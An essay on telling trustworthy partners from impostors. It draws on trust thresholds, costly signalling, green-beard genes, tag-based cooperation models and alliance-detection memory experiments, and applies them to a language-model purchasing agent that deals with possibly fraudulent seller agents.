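# Recognising trustworthy agents: what evolved coalition detection and deception suggest for AI systems

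## Why telling allies from impostors is hard

Animals, people and, more recently, computer programs often do better working with others than alone, as long as the others do their part. Biologists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have all studied how an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) can pick partners who will. Often the agent is looking for allies, the fellow members of a coalition, which is a set of agents who help one another, often in competition with others. Allies are hard to identify because of impostors, agents that show the signs of an ally without being one. Biologists call them mimics.

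Suppose a company hands its purchasing to a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to read messages, choose actions and carry them out. This one places orders and pays for them. One hundred unknown agents, each acting for a seller, offer it a deal. Ninety are honest, and ten are impostors that will take the money and deliver nothing. A deal with an honest agent gains 1 point, a deal with an impostor loses 4, and a refusal yields 0. The purchasing agent has the proportions of honest agents and impostors but can't tell which agents are impostors.

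It makes 90 − 40 = 50 points if it accepts everyone, and would make 90 if it could spot every impostor. So recognising impostors is worth at most 40 points here, and a method that uses up more than that isn't worth having.

### The threshold for trusting

Let p be the probability that a particular seller is honest. Accepting the deal yields p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4 on average. This is above zero, and so better than refusing, when p is greater than 0.8. For any gain G and loss L, accepting is better when p exceeds L/(G + L). Without other information, each seller is honest with probability 0.9, so the purchasing agent should accept every deal.

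The sociologist James Coleman expressed the same rule as odds. His *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982) treated placing trust as a bet, which a rational actor takes if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G. In the purchasing case, the odds of honesty are 9 to 1 and the ratio of loss to gain is 4 to 1, so the bet is a good one. If the company could lose 20 points to an impostor instead of 4, the threshold for P would rise to about 0.95, and a seller with a 0.9 chance of being honest would no longer be worth dealing with.

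Coleman also explained that a truster seeks information to move its estimate of P as far as possible from the point where the decision could go either way. A fact about a seller therefore matters to the purchasing agent's decision only if it could push the probability of honesty from 0.9 to below 0.8.

The threshold doesn't describe people very well. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, asked participants for the lowest chance of a good outcome they would accept in place of a sure payoff. They demanded a higher chance when another person's choice decided the outcome than in an equivalent gamble, so people seem to mind being betrayed, apart from what they lose by it. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust Versus Rationality*, argue that people trust partly because they believe they ought to, which would lead some to trust when the bet is bad. The threshold is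 best read as a rule for deciding well, given the payoffs. A designer can write it into a purchasing agent, although a model trained on human writing may also have picked up some human habits.

The rule has a more serious limitation, which the economist Harvey James raised about Coleman's later version of the model. In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, James (2001) objects that the model takes the probability of honesty, p, as given, without explaining how the truster gets it or how evidence changes it. The calculation is trivial once the truster has p, so the recognition problem is how to get it.

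### Why cooperators need to find one another

Agents' ability to recognise honest partners also affects whether any honest partners remain. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators then get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, two players who both defect for this reason end up worse off than two who cooperate.

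*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that when a whole population plays the game, with partners meeting at random and successful strategies spreading through reproduction or imitation, defectors do better than cooperators in any mixture of the two. Cooperators therefore die out, and the average payoff falls continuously from 2 points when everybody cooperates to 0 when nobody does.

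Cooperators can escape this if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose that a share r of all meetings pairs like with like and the rest are random. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive help in the random meetings, but only cooperators receive it in the like-with-like meetings. This gives cooperators an average advantage of r times the benefit b of being helped, while they bear the cost c of helping in every meeting. They therefore do better than defectors when r is greater than c/b. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a 2013 paper on games of this kind, gives the same condition for cooperation to hold out against defectors. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, more than a third of meetings have to be like with like.

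*A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2008) makes the point for larger groups, where each cooperator contributes to a common pool that everyone shares. Cooperation spreads whenever its benefit exceeds its cost if cooperators meet only each other, but it always loses if every group contains exactly one cooperator. Helpers and those they help don't need to be relatives, or even genetically similar, as long as those who carry the helping trait receive more help than those who don't. Fletcher and Doebeli acknowledge that this leaves open the hard question of what brings cooperators together. Sometimes they come together without recognising each other, as when offspring stay near their birthplace and so end up among kin. Reputation can also bring them together, and Nowak's condition for this has the same form: the probability of knowing a partner's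 reputation has to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b.

The purchasing agent's market has a similar weakness. If the agent can't tell sellers apart, honest sellers and impostors receive orders at the same rate. An impostor probably earns more on each order because it saves the cost of delivering, so more sellers will be tempted to become impostors. Once impostors make up 20 of the 100, accepting everyone yields 80 − 80 = 0. With 21, the agent should refuse all the sellers, including the 79 who would have dealt honestly. Honest sellers, too, therefore have a strong interest in being recognisable.

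### Hidden qualities and visible signs

In their 2001 chapter "Trust in Signs", the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta offer an explanation of why allies can't just make themselves known. They start by observing that trust is only a problem when the truster has two types of partner in mind. One type will exploit the truster if given the chance. The other has some quality that holds it back, which could be honesty, but could also be an interest in future business or being too rich to bother with petty theft.

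The qualities that make someone trustworthy can't be observed directly, so people infer them from signs. They may judge honesty, for example, from a face, a jacket, a signature or a way of speaking. This is how trusters deal with what Bacharach and Gambetta call the primary problem of trust, "can I trust this person to do X?" But once people trust a sign, those who lack the quality behind it have a reason to fake it. If buyers take a steady gaze as evidence of honesty, swindlers will practise one. They will also hide signs of dishonesty, which Bacharach and Gambetta count as copying too, since the swindler is imitating the absence of a bad sign. The truster must therefore also judge whether the sign itself can be trusted. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, the volume that contains their chapter, reports that Bacharach and Gambetta regard this secondary problem as the central one.

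An example from Coleman shows how easy the second question is to miss. A prominent Norwegian shipowner telephones the manager of the Norwegian department at Hambros, a London merchant bank. He needs £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam won't release one of his ships without cash. The manager sends a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, and within three minutes the shipyard knows that the money is there. There is no contract. Coleman rightly analyses the episode as a judgement about the shipowner's honesty and ability to repay, but the manager was also relying on the voice on the line being the shipowner's. The shipowner's excellent repayment record would not protect the bank against someone who could imitate him. Similarly, the bank in Amsterdam was relying on the telex having come from Hambros.

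Some signs still separate honest agents from impostors. A sign does this if it is worth giving for an honest agent but not for an impostor, considering what each stands to gain from being believed. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, calls this a costly signal. Few signs separate the two perfectly. More often, a minority of impostors find the sign worth faking, and it remains somewhat informative as long as they stay a minority. Raising the stakes can make a sign less reliable, because one that is too expensive to fake for a small order may be worth faking for a large one. Some honest agents also can't produce the sign that everyone asks for, and they get turned away with the impostors.

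In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues (2011) studied how software agents could infer a stranger's hidden qualities (the krypta) from its observable ones (the manifesta), using the category the stranger belongs to. A language-model agent faces this task whenever it deals with parties outside the organisation that runs it, such as when it buys from a seller's agent, passes part of a job to an outside service, or answers an email from somebody else's assistant. Often it has no history with the other party and little to go on except text. A person needs years to acquire a convincing accent, but a program can reproduce a company's name, tone and claims of certification with almost no effort. Signs that depend on a secret, such as a cryptographic key, are an exception.

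### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Because signs are imperfect, any check that relies on them will make mistakes, and the mistakes come in two kinds. Suppose that the purchasing agent has a check that flags 80% of impostors and 10% of honest sellers, and that it refuses everyone the check flags. The hundred offers then come out like this:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90 honest sellers | 81 | 9 (false alarms) |
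| 10 impostors | 2 (misses) | 8 (hits) |

A hit is an impostor that the check catches, and a false alarm is an honest agent that the check mistakes for an impostor. The purchasing agent now makes 81 − 8 = 73 points, compared with 50 if it accepts everyone, though a weak enough check can leave it with less than 50. More than half of the sellers it turns away are honest, but this can be worthwhile because a false alarm forgoes only 1 point and a hit saves 4. Making the check stricter therefore raises the agent's score as long as it turns away fewer than four more honest sellers for each additional impostor it catches.

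How much a flag means also depends on the base rate, the share of impostors in the population. If ten sellers in a hundred are impostors, a flagged seller is honest with probability 9/17, or about 0.53. This is well under the threshold of 0.8, so the purchasing agent should refuse to deal. If only one in a hundred is an impostor, the same check flags on average 9.9 honest sellers and 0.8 impostors, so a flagged seller is honest with probability of about 0.93. The flag lowers that probability from 0.99, but it is still above the threshold, so the agent should deal.

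The check also stops being useful when impostors are too common. If 60 of 100 sellers are impostors, 36 honest sellers and 12 impostors pass the check. A seller that passes is honest with probability 0.75, which is too low for these payoffs, so the purchasing agent should refuse it anyway. With these payoffs, the check is useful only when impostors make up between roughly 3% and 53% of the population. Without the base rate and the payoffs, a detector's accuracy is little help in deciding whether to use it.

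### What evolution may have supplied

Evolutionary psychology bears on this problem because human ancestors repeatedly had to tell allies from impostors. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the mind as a set of information-processing machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of hunter-gatherer life. On this view, people have specialised mechanisms for recognising allies, rather than relying on general intelligence alone, because individuals who recognised allies well left more descendants.

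Tooby and Cosmides argue in *Groups in Mind* that two individuals can usually defeat one, and three can defeat two, so forming alliances should be useful in almost any species. Yet few species do it much. They think this is because coalitions pose difficult information-processing problems, which close kinship makes easier by aligning the members' interests. Robust coalitions that reach beyond close kin are most notable in large-brained social animals such as chimpanzees, dolphins and humans. This pattern fits their claim that humans have many evolved psychological mechanisms for dealing with coalitions. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that clever animals apply their general intelligence to one another, and comparing species can't settle which is right.

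Objections to evolutionary psychology are common, especially among philosophers of biology; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* entry describes the criticisms from philosophers of mind as less sweeping. The philosopher Subrena Smith, one of the sharpest critics, argues in a piece for ProSocial World (2020) that the field has a "matching problem" it cannot solve. To explain a present-day mental mechanism by selection, researchers have to show that it matches one that ancestral humans had, but very little evidence of prehistoric minds survives. A reply on the same site, *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, fairly points out that a hypothesis can be true even if nobody can test it, and maintains that Smith's own paper suggests a way around the problem. Experiments on living people can show that they are good at noticing cheats, or that they sort strangers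 by group, but showing that selection built those abilities for that purpose requires a different kind of evidence.

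## Choosing a marker to recognise allies by

An agent that can't observe honesty directly can look for a marker, an observable feature such as an accent, a badge or a label that shows who belongs. Modellers often call this a tag. In a 1964 thought experiment, the biologist William Hamilton described the simplest way a marker could work. He imagined a single gene that gives its bearers a visible feature, the ability to recognise it in others, and a habit of helping anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as the feature in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and biologists have called such genes green beards ever since.

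Bearers of a green-beard gene could meet non-bearers all day and lose nothing, because they would help only each other.

### Keeping the marker and the help together

A green beard is a good guide to who will help only as long as no mutation can separate the beard from the helping. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, bearers that help each other get 2 points per meeting, but a mutant that has the beard and doesn't help gets 3 when it meets a helper. The mutant and its descendants leave more offspring than the helpers, until a green beard is no longer evidence that its bearer will help.

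Some microbes seem to meet this condition. *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors* recounts how the biologist David Haig suggested this could work, through a protein on the cell surface that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. The protein would be both the visible feature and the means of recognising it, and sticking together would bring about the help. A cell couldn't display the protein without also sticking. The paper presents a bacterial protein, TraA, as an example. Cells with matching versions of TraA recognise each other, fuse their outer membranes and share resources. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, describe another candidate. Using the gene puts yeast cells at a disadvantage, but those that use it preferentially stick together and protect one another from stress.

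A marker is less reliable when an organism can keep it after losing the altruism that normally accompanies it. When food runs out, cells of the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather to form a stalk topped with spores, and the cells in the stalk die. They recognise their partners with two proteins, a signal and a receptor. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the receptor. The mutants produced more spores than usual, while the normal cells produced more of the stalk. Since the signal is a separate protein, a mutant can presumably still display it after losing the receptor, which leads to altruism.

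In the best-known green beard in an animal, workers in fire-ant colonies with several queens kill queens that lack the b version of a gene. Every egg-laying queen in these colonies has one copy of b and one of the other version, B. For *Selfish genes*, Keller and Ross (1998) took young queens from colonies in Georgia, kept them away from other queens for three days so that they would start to mature, and put them back. Among queens 11 to 14 days old, workers attacked 10 of the 11 that had two copies of B and none of the 327 that had one copy of each version. When the researchers let 50 such attacks continue, every queen died within 15 minutes.

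The attackers were mostly workers that carried b. About 79% of the workers around the attacked queens had at least one copy, compared with 66% of those around queens that the colony left alone. The real difference is probably larger, because Keller and Ross couldn't separate attackers from bystanders. Workers with b were no more likely than others to attack ants of another species, so they weren't just more aggressive in general. The marker appears to be a smell. When the researchers rubbed workers against queens with two copies of B and returned them to their nestmates, the nestmates killed four out of ten. They killed none of the ten workers that had been rubbed against the other queens.

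Keller and Ross couldn't tell whether all this comes from one gene or from several that ants inherit together. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* (Ross, 2018) describes a supergene, a block of genes that the usual reshuffling between chromosomes rarely breaks up. Such a block can have the same effects as Hamilton's single gene. The b version would probably have taken over entirely if ants with two copies of it didn't die young.

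Clear cases are rare, though. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* lists candidates from fungi to vertebrates, but finds little evidence that most of those that cause helping explain who cooperates with whom in nature. Keller and Ross suggest that green beards are hard to find partly because a successful one usually spreads to the whole population, leaving no individuals without it for comparison.

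Software labels are very unlike a green beard, because nothing ties a label's text to the behaviour of the program that sends it. Suppose that 80 of the 90 honest sellers in the purchasing agent's market, and one of the ten impostors, display a trade association's label. If the purchasing agent deals only with labelled sellers, it makes 80 − 4 = 76 points, compared with 50 if it accepts everyone. Then the other nine impostors copy the label into their messages. If the purchasing agent keeps to its rule, it now makes 80 − 40 = 40 points. It would make 50 by ignoring the label, because the rule now excludes ten honest sellers and no impostors.

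### Helping whoever looks similar

Perhaps evolution could assemble the link between marker and help from separate parts. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated agents that have no memory of each other and no information about anyone's past conduct. Each agent has a marker, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance, which is how different another agent's marker can be before it refuses to help. The simulation runs as follows:

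1. Each of 100 agents starts with a random marker and a random tolerance, both between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent gets three chances to help, each time with a randomly chosen partner. Agent A helps agent B if |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A, where t is an agent's marker and T its tolerance. Helping takes 0.1 from A's score and adds 1 to B's.
3. The program compares each agent with another random agent, and whichever has the higher score gets one offspring.
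4. The offspring inherits its parent's marker and tolerance. With probability 0.1 it gets a new random marker instead. Also with probability 0.1, its tolerance shifts up or down by a random amount, typically around 0.01. If the shift would take the tolerance below zero, the program sets it to zero.
5. The offspring replace their parents, and the program returns to step 2. A run lasts 30,000 generations.

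A population of four is small enough to work through by hand. Let each agent have one chance to help each of the other three:

| Agent | Marker | Tolerance | Helps | Receives | Pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.03 | B, C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.03 | A, C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.005 | nobody | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.03 | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C does best because its marker is close enough for A and B to help it, while its own tolerance is too low for it to help them. No other agent's marker is close to D's. Suppose the program compares A with C, B with D, C with A, and D with B. The winners are C, B, C and B, so the next generation has two copies of B and two of C.

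If nothing mutates, each copy of B helps all three others and receives help only from the other B, for a score of 0.7. Each copy of C receives help from all three others but helps only the other C, for a score of 2.9, so C's descendants will probably take over in the next generation or two. Once they have, all four agents have the marker 0.52. The difference between any two of them is then zero, so even with a tolerance of 0.005 they all help each other, and each scores 2.7.

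The full simulation follows a similar course. Two random markers are a third apart on average, so a random tolerance covers the gap about two times in three, and the donation rate (the share of chances to help that agents take) starts at about 67%. It then drops as agents with low tolerances do well at the expense of the others. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe, it had fallen to 43% by generation 70. By then, a few small groups of agents with similar markers and low tolerances had formed by chance. One such group usually grows to 75–80% of the population, and the donation rate recovers.

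This stability doesn't last, because tolerance within the dominant group tends to drift upwards. Eventually a mutant with a nearby marker and a low tolerance does what C did, and its descendants become the next dominant group. Over 30 runs, including these changes of dominant group, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help.

Agents have to meet often enough for this to work. The donation rate is below 5% when agents get one or two chances to help per generation instead of three, and 79% when they get ten. Raising the helper's loss from each donation to 0.3 makes almost no difference, but the rate falls to 25% at 0.5 and to 2% at 0.6.

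### Agents that had no choice

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt spotted a problem with the rule that tolerance can't go below zero. It forces two agents with identical markers to help each other. Since up to 97% of a dominant group shares one marker, most of the cooperation in the simulation is compulsory. In the example, C's descendants help each other because the program doesn't let them refuse.

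Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation, changing it only to let tolerance fall very slightly below zero. An agent with a negative tolerance helps nobody, not even its exact double. If one of C's four descendants were like this, it would score 3.0 while the others scored 1.7. The average donation rate over 30 runs fell from 73.6% to 1.5%.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced this result, but replied that Roberts and Sherratt's version produces agents that never help at an unusually high rate. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 has about a one-in-six chance of becoming a non-helper whenever its tolerance mutates, so a population of 100 such agents would produce one or two new non-helpers in every generation. Cooperation could emerge again when the modellers made these mutations less common, or when they gave agents a separate trait that determined whether they ever helped. How much cooperation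 emerged depended on the rate of such mutations, the number of meetings and how much an agent gave up by helping, among other things.

They didn't dispute that non-helpers can ruin any particular group. They argued that a new group with a different marker can grow while the old one collapses, so cooperation survives in the population as a whole. This seems right, but the figure of 73.6% still depended on agents being unable to refuse. The reply also implies that the decisive factor is the rate at which non-helpers appear. In a market of software agents, that rate depends on how much somebody is willing to pay to run them, and it may rise just when the honest sellers are doing well.

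### Neighbours and relatives

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) let agents refuse to help their own kind from the start, and placed them on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each agent has one of four markers and two rules. One rule governs its behaviour towards the in-group, the agents that share its marker, and the other its behaviour towards the out-group, those that don't. In each round, agents play a prisoner's dilemma with up to four immediate neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03, from a starting value of 0.12. Offspring go into an empty cell next to their parent, and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of dying each round. After 2,000 rounds, agents that favoured their in-group dominated:

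| Helps in-group | Helps out-group | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | 2% |

Agents that help all others are competitive until the grid fills up, after about 300 rounds. Then clusters with different markers meet, and agents that favour their in-group accept help from across the border without returning it.

The markers account for which strategy wins this contest, but they contribute little to cooperation. Because offspring live next to their parents, most neighbours are relatives, and agents mainly help others that behave as they do. On a grid without markers, about 80% of agents cooperate. With the four markers but no grid, agents that favour their in-group make up only 23% of the population, or 10% if everyone has four interactions per round. Most of the rest help nobody. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* found that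 cooperation rises when groups are removed from Hammond and Axelrod's model.

Favouring the in-group works on the grid because a shared marker usually indicates shared descent. A neighbour with the same marker is a relative 89% of the time. If offspring take a different marker from their parent 30% of the time, agents that help everyone overtake those that favour their in-group.

This helps software agents less than it first appears to. Two copies of a program are more alike than any two relatives, but copies of a language model take much of their conduct from whoever instructs them, whereas the agents on the grid inherit theirs along with their marker. An honest seller and an impostor might well run on the same model, so even a label that truthfully identified the model would reveal little about the deal on offer. Inside one company's network, the network's boundary is the equivalent of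 the grid. If it keeps outsiders out, the agents can cooperate without labels, but agents in an open market have no such neighbourhood to rely on.

### Changing the marker before impostors catch up

The dominant marker in Riolo's simulation keeps changing, and this may be why cooperation survives. Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen developed the idea in 2006 with a model in which one gene determines the colour of an agent's beard and another determines whether it helps agents with the same colour. Cooperators with a rare colour do well at first. Impostors with that colour eventually appear, exploit the cooperators and multiply, but by then other cooperators may be doing well with a colour that impostors haven't yet acquired. Jansen and van Baalen called this process beard chromodynamics. For cooperation to last, cooperators have to establish new colours faster than impostors acquire them.

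How fast is fast enough? Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, worked this out for a population without any spatial structure. Suppose that agents occasionally switch between cooperating and defecting. At rate u they switch and keep their marker, which is how impostors arise among cooperators. At rate v they switch and change their marker too, which is how a defector can start cooperating afresh under a marker that nobody is exploiting. With b and c again standing for the benefit and the cost of helping, cooperators are more common than defectors on average when

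b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

In a population that learns by imitation, every combination of marker and behaviour might be equally likely to arise. If there are K markers, a switch to a different marker is then K − 1 times as likely as a switch under the same one, and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

Adding up payoffs gives the same result. When cooperators and defectors share a marker, cooperators get b − c from each other and −c from defectors, while defectors get b from cooperators and 0 from each other. When their markers differ, cooperators still get b − c from each other and all other payoffs are 0. For every contest in which they share a marker, there are K − 1 in which their markers differ, so the cooperators' payoffs add up to K(b − c) − c and the defectors' to b. The cooperators' total is larger when b/c exceeds (K + 1)/(K − 1).

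With two markers, the benefit of cooperation has to be more than three times the cost for cooperators to outnumber defectors on average over a long time. With three markers the ratio has to exceed 2, and with 101 markers it has to exceed only 1.02. Even when the ratio is high enough, the population still goes through periods in which almost everyone defects.

Traulsen and Nowak derived the formula assuming that switches are rare and differences in reproductive success are small. If separate genes control the marker and the behaviour, both rarely change at once, so v is tiny and the required benefit is very large. Jansen and van Baalen's model has separate genes and needs spatial structure to compensate. Cooperators also do badly if impostors with every possible marker are always present, because a new group then has no impostor-free marker to start with.

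Traulsen and Nowak give file-sharing networks as an example. Cooperators contribute good files, while defectors only download. Some networks admit only acquaintances of existing members, but defectors can eventually get in, and the cooperators then have to start a new network.

A group of software agents could change its label every minute, but an impostor that can read the new label can copy it just as quickly. If impostors appeared under the current label ten times as often as cooperators established a new one, the benefit would have to be 21 times the cost, according to the formula. This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that switches are rare, and here they would be frequent. An impostor can also store every label it has seen and try each in turn. The group can stay ahead of impostors only if its members can share the new label secretly. The label then works as a handshake,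 a prearranged sequence of moves or messages by which agents identify each other, and it protects the group because impostors don't know it.

### Markers that are not worth faking

Impostors have a reason to copy every marker discussed so far. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, looked for a situation in which impostors would have no such reason. They doubt that distinctive dress and dialect evolved to direct altruism towards fellow members of an ethnic group, because cheaters would adopt them too. They suggest that these markers help people find others who share their norms. Someone who moves to a new village can't guess all of its rules in advance, and is likely to make damaging mistakes even with good intentions.

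In their model, each person follows one of two norms, 0 or 1. When two people interact, they get 1 + d each if they follow the same norm, where d is the gain from coordinating, and 1 each if they follow different norms. If a follower of norm 0 dresses like people who follow norm 1, the disguise attracts partners who follow norm 1, and the deceiver and these partners each get 1 instead of 1 + d. Because deceivers lose by faking the marker, it can stay honest however little effort it takes to display.

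McElreath and colleagues show that some mixing between groups is enough for an arbitrary marker to start indicating a norm. If 90% of people in a group follow norm 1 and 90% wear marker 1, with no connection between the two, then 81% have both and 1% have neither. In a neighbouring group of equal size the proportions are reversed, so 1% have both and 81% have neither. If the two groups merge, 82% of the combined population has either both or neither. A person who wears marker 1 now follows norm 1 with probability 0.82, although within each original group wearing the marker did not make a person more likely to follow the norm.

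The connection between marker and norm can then strengthen if people prefer partners who wear their own marker and imitate those who are successful. The preference for partners with the same marker means that people with the common combinations of marker and norm coordinate more often and get higher payoffs. Imitation then spreads these combinations. The process fails when people too often take their marker from one person and their norm from another, or when they pay too little attention to markers in choosing partners. In the simulations, groups never developed stable differences in markers without stable differences in norms.

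The model predicts that markers should be most distinct along the boundaries between groups, where people are most likely to meet someone with the wrong norm. McElreath and colleagues mention data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem to fit this prediction, but they consider the data inadequate to test it. Their argument shows that a marker can stay reliable even when it is easy to adopt, but not how many real ethnic markers arose this way.

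Unlike the others, this condition can hold even when a marker can be copied freely. A seller's agent might label its messages to show which data format it uses, or whether its prices include tax. Anyone can copy such a label, but a seller that uses it falsely will receive orders it can't process or get into arguments about the bill. The purchasing agent can therefore generally trust these labels.

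The right format and a truthful label don't show whether the goods will arrive, which is what the buyer most needs to know. An impostor needs the order to go through as much as an honest seller does, so it will get both right. But it has a reason to lie if the label is a promise of delivery, because it gains a great deal when the buyer believes that promise.

McElreath and colleagues describe how punishment can turn the second kind of situation into the first. If a group of cooperators fines defectors 2 points in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer who defects ends up with 1 point instead of 3. Cooperating yields 2, so the newcomer does best by following the norm. A marker can then come to indicate that norm as it would any other. However, the marker only helps people find the cooperation, which the punishment sustains.

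For the purchasing agent, this could be a deposit. Suppose an impostor gains 4 points on each order it fails to deliver, and a seller can use a certain label only after leaving 5 points with a third party, which gives them to the buyer if the goods don't arrive. If every failure is detected, the impostor loses a point per order by faking the label. If only half are detected, the expected penalty is 2.5 points and faking is profitable again, unless the deposit is more than 8 points. An honest seller gets its deposit back, so it loses little beyond the use of the money for a while. The third party has to be honest and able to establish whether the goods arrived. It also has to check that the seller using the label is the one that paid the deposit, since anyone can still copy the label's text.

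## Working out who is allied with whom from behaviour

An impostor can quickly copy a badge, but taking someone's side in a fight is harder to fake because it can be dangerous. An agent that has watched who sides with whom can also judge whether a badge is a reliable sign of alliance. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that the human mind tracks alliances this way without deliberate effort.

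According to the alliance-detection hypothesis, people notice when others help each other or take sides. Such moments are rare, so people also notice observable features that go with them, such as dress, dialect or skin colour, and use these to guess how others will behave. If a feature stops predicting who sides with whom, people should notice it less.

Race is a good test of the hypothesis. Earlier research suggested that people register the race, sex and age of everyone they meet, whatever the situation. Kurzban and colleagues considered this plausible for sex and age, but not for race. Hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and rarely moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to look like another race. Natural selection therefore could not have favoured a mechanism for noticing race. Perhaps people notice it only because,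 in many modern societies, it predicts who associates with whom. If so, they should notice it less in situations where it does not predict this.

### Who said what

Asking people directly whether they sort strangers by race would be unlikely to produce reliable answers. Kurzban and colleagues instead used a memory test that psychologists had relied on since the 1970s:

1. A participant sees photographs of eight young men, one at a time, each with a sentence from an argument. The men belong to two basketball teams that had a fight the previous season. Each man speaks three times, and each of the 24 sentences stays on the screen for 8.5 seconds. The only instruction is to form an impression of the speakers.
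2. The participant does an unrelated task for a minute.
3. All eight photographs appear together, and the sentences return in random order. The participant, who had no warning of this, has to pick the man who said each one.

People make many mistakes on this test, and the mistakes show how they have sorted the speakers. They tend to confuse teammates with each other if they have registered which team each man belongs to, and men of the same race if they have registered race.

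Each team has two black and two white members. For any sentence, one of the seven wrong photographs therefore shows a man of the same team and race as the speaker. Two show a teammate of the other race, two an opponent of the same race, and two an opponent of the other race. To correct for this difference, the researchers halve the number of mistakes in each of the last three categories. Suppose a participant makes 4, 4, 6 and 2 mistakes respectively, which become 4, 2, 3 and 1. Same-race mistakes then outnumber different-race mistakes by 7 to 3, and same-team mistakes outnumber different-team mistakes by 6 to 4. This participant has sorted the men by both race and team, but more by race. Random guessing would produce differences of about zero.

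The researchers summarise each difference across participants as an effect size, r, which is near 0 if people ignore a category and approaches 1 if they consistently sort by it. In one version of the experiment all the men wore the same colour, so only their words revealed their team. In the other, each team had its own colour. Kurzban and colleagues also ran both versions with teams of men and women instead of black and white men. In the table, the first figure is for identical shirts and the second for team colours:

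| Teams mixed by | Sorting by team | Sorting by race or sex |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.49 |
| Race, with new photographs | not given | 0.57 → 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.35 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.84 |

Although participants saw the argument for less than four minutes, team colours reduced sorting by race in both sets of photographs. In the second set, the remaining effect of 0.15 was too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction does not seem to have happened because noticing the teams used up participants' attention, since they sorted by sex more strongly than by race and still sorted by team just as well.

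### A replication and a missing baseline

Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the main comparison with 463 participants recruited online in the United States. They published their plan in advance and chose a sample large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the effect they expected from earlier results.

Team colours again made people sort much more by team. People also sorted less by race, but the effect size was only 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. This is weak evidence that team colours reduce sorting by race, because the data were less than twice as probable if they have this effect as if they have none. Participants still sorted clearly by race when the teams wore different colours (r = 0.40). In an earlier attempt with a smaller sample, David Johnson and Joseph Cesario found a reduction of about the same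 size, but it was not statistically significant.

The original experiment also had a more basic problem, which went unnoticed for nearly 20 years. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...*, pointed out that race failed to predict team membership in both versions of the experiment, which differed only in the shirts. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to measure how strongly people sort by race when there are no teams, then see whether adding teams makes a difference. The 2001 experiments never measured that baseline. The replication copied their design, so neither its weak result nor the original result is strong evidence for or against the hypothesis.

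Pietraszewski found two further faults. The correction for the unequal numbers of wrong photographs biased the effect sizes. Also, when the speakers wear team colours during the memory test, a participant can work out from a sentence which team its speaker was on and then choose anyone in that colour. This inflates sorting by team and may slightly weaken sorting by any other category in the experiment.

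### Cooperation without a common enemy

*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) already included the right baseline. The researchers first measured how much participants sorted speakers by race and sex when the speakers had no connection with each other. Participants believed they were reading excerpts from separate interviews.

Other participants saw the same photographs with a friendly conversation on a bus between volunteers from two charities, who had met there. Habitat for Humanity was building houses, and Partners in Health was improving nutrition. Everyone wore the same grey shirt, so participants could tell the groups apart only by what the volunteers said about their work. A volunteer who mentioned measuring soil quality, for example, had to be from Partners in Health.

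| Category | No groups | Two charities |
|---|---|---|
| Race, among men | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Race, among women | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Sex | 0.78 | 0.75 |

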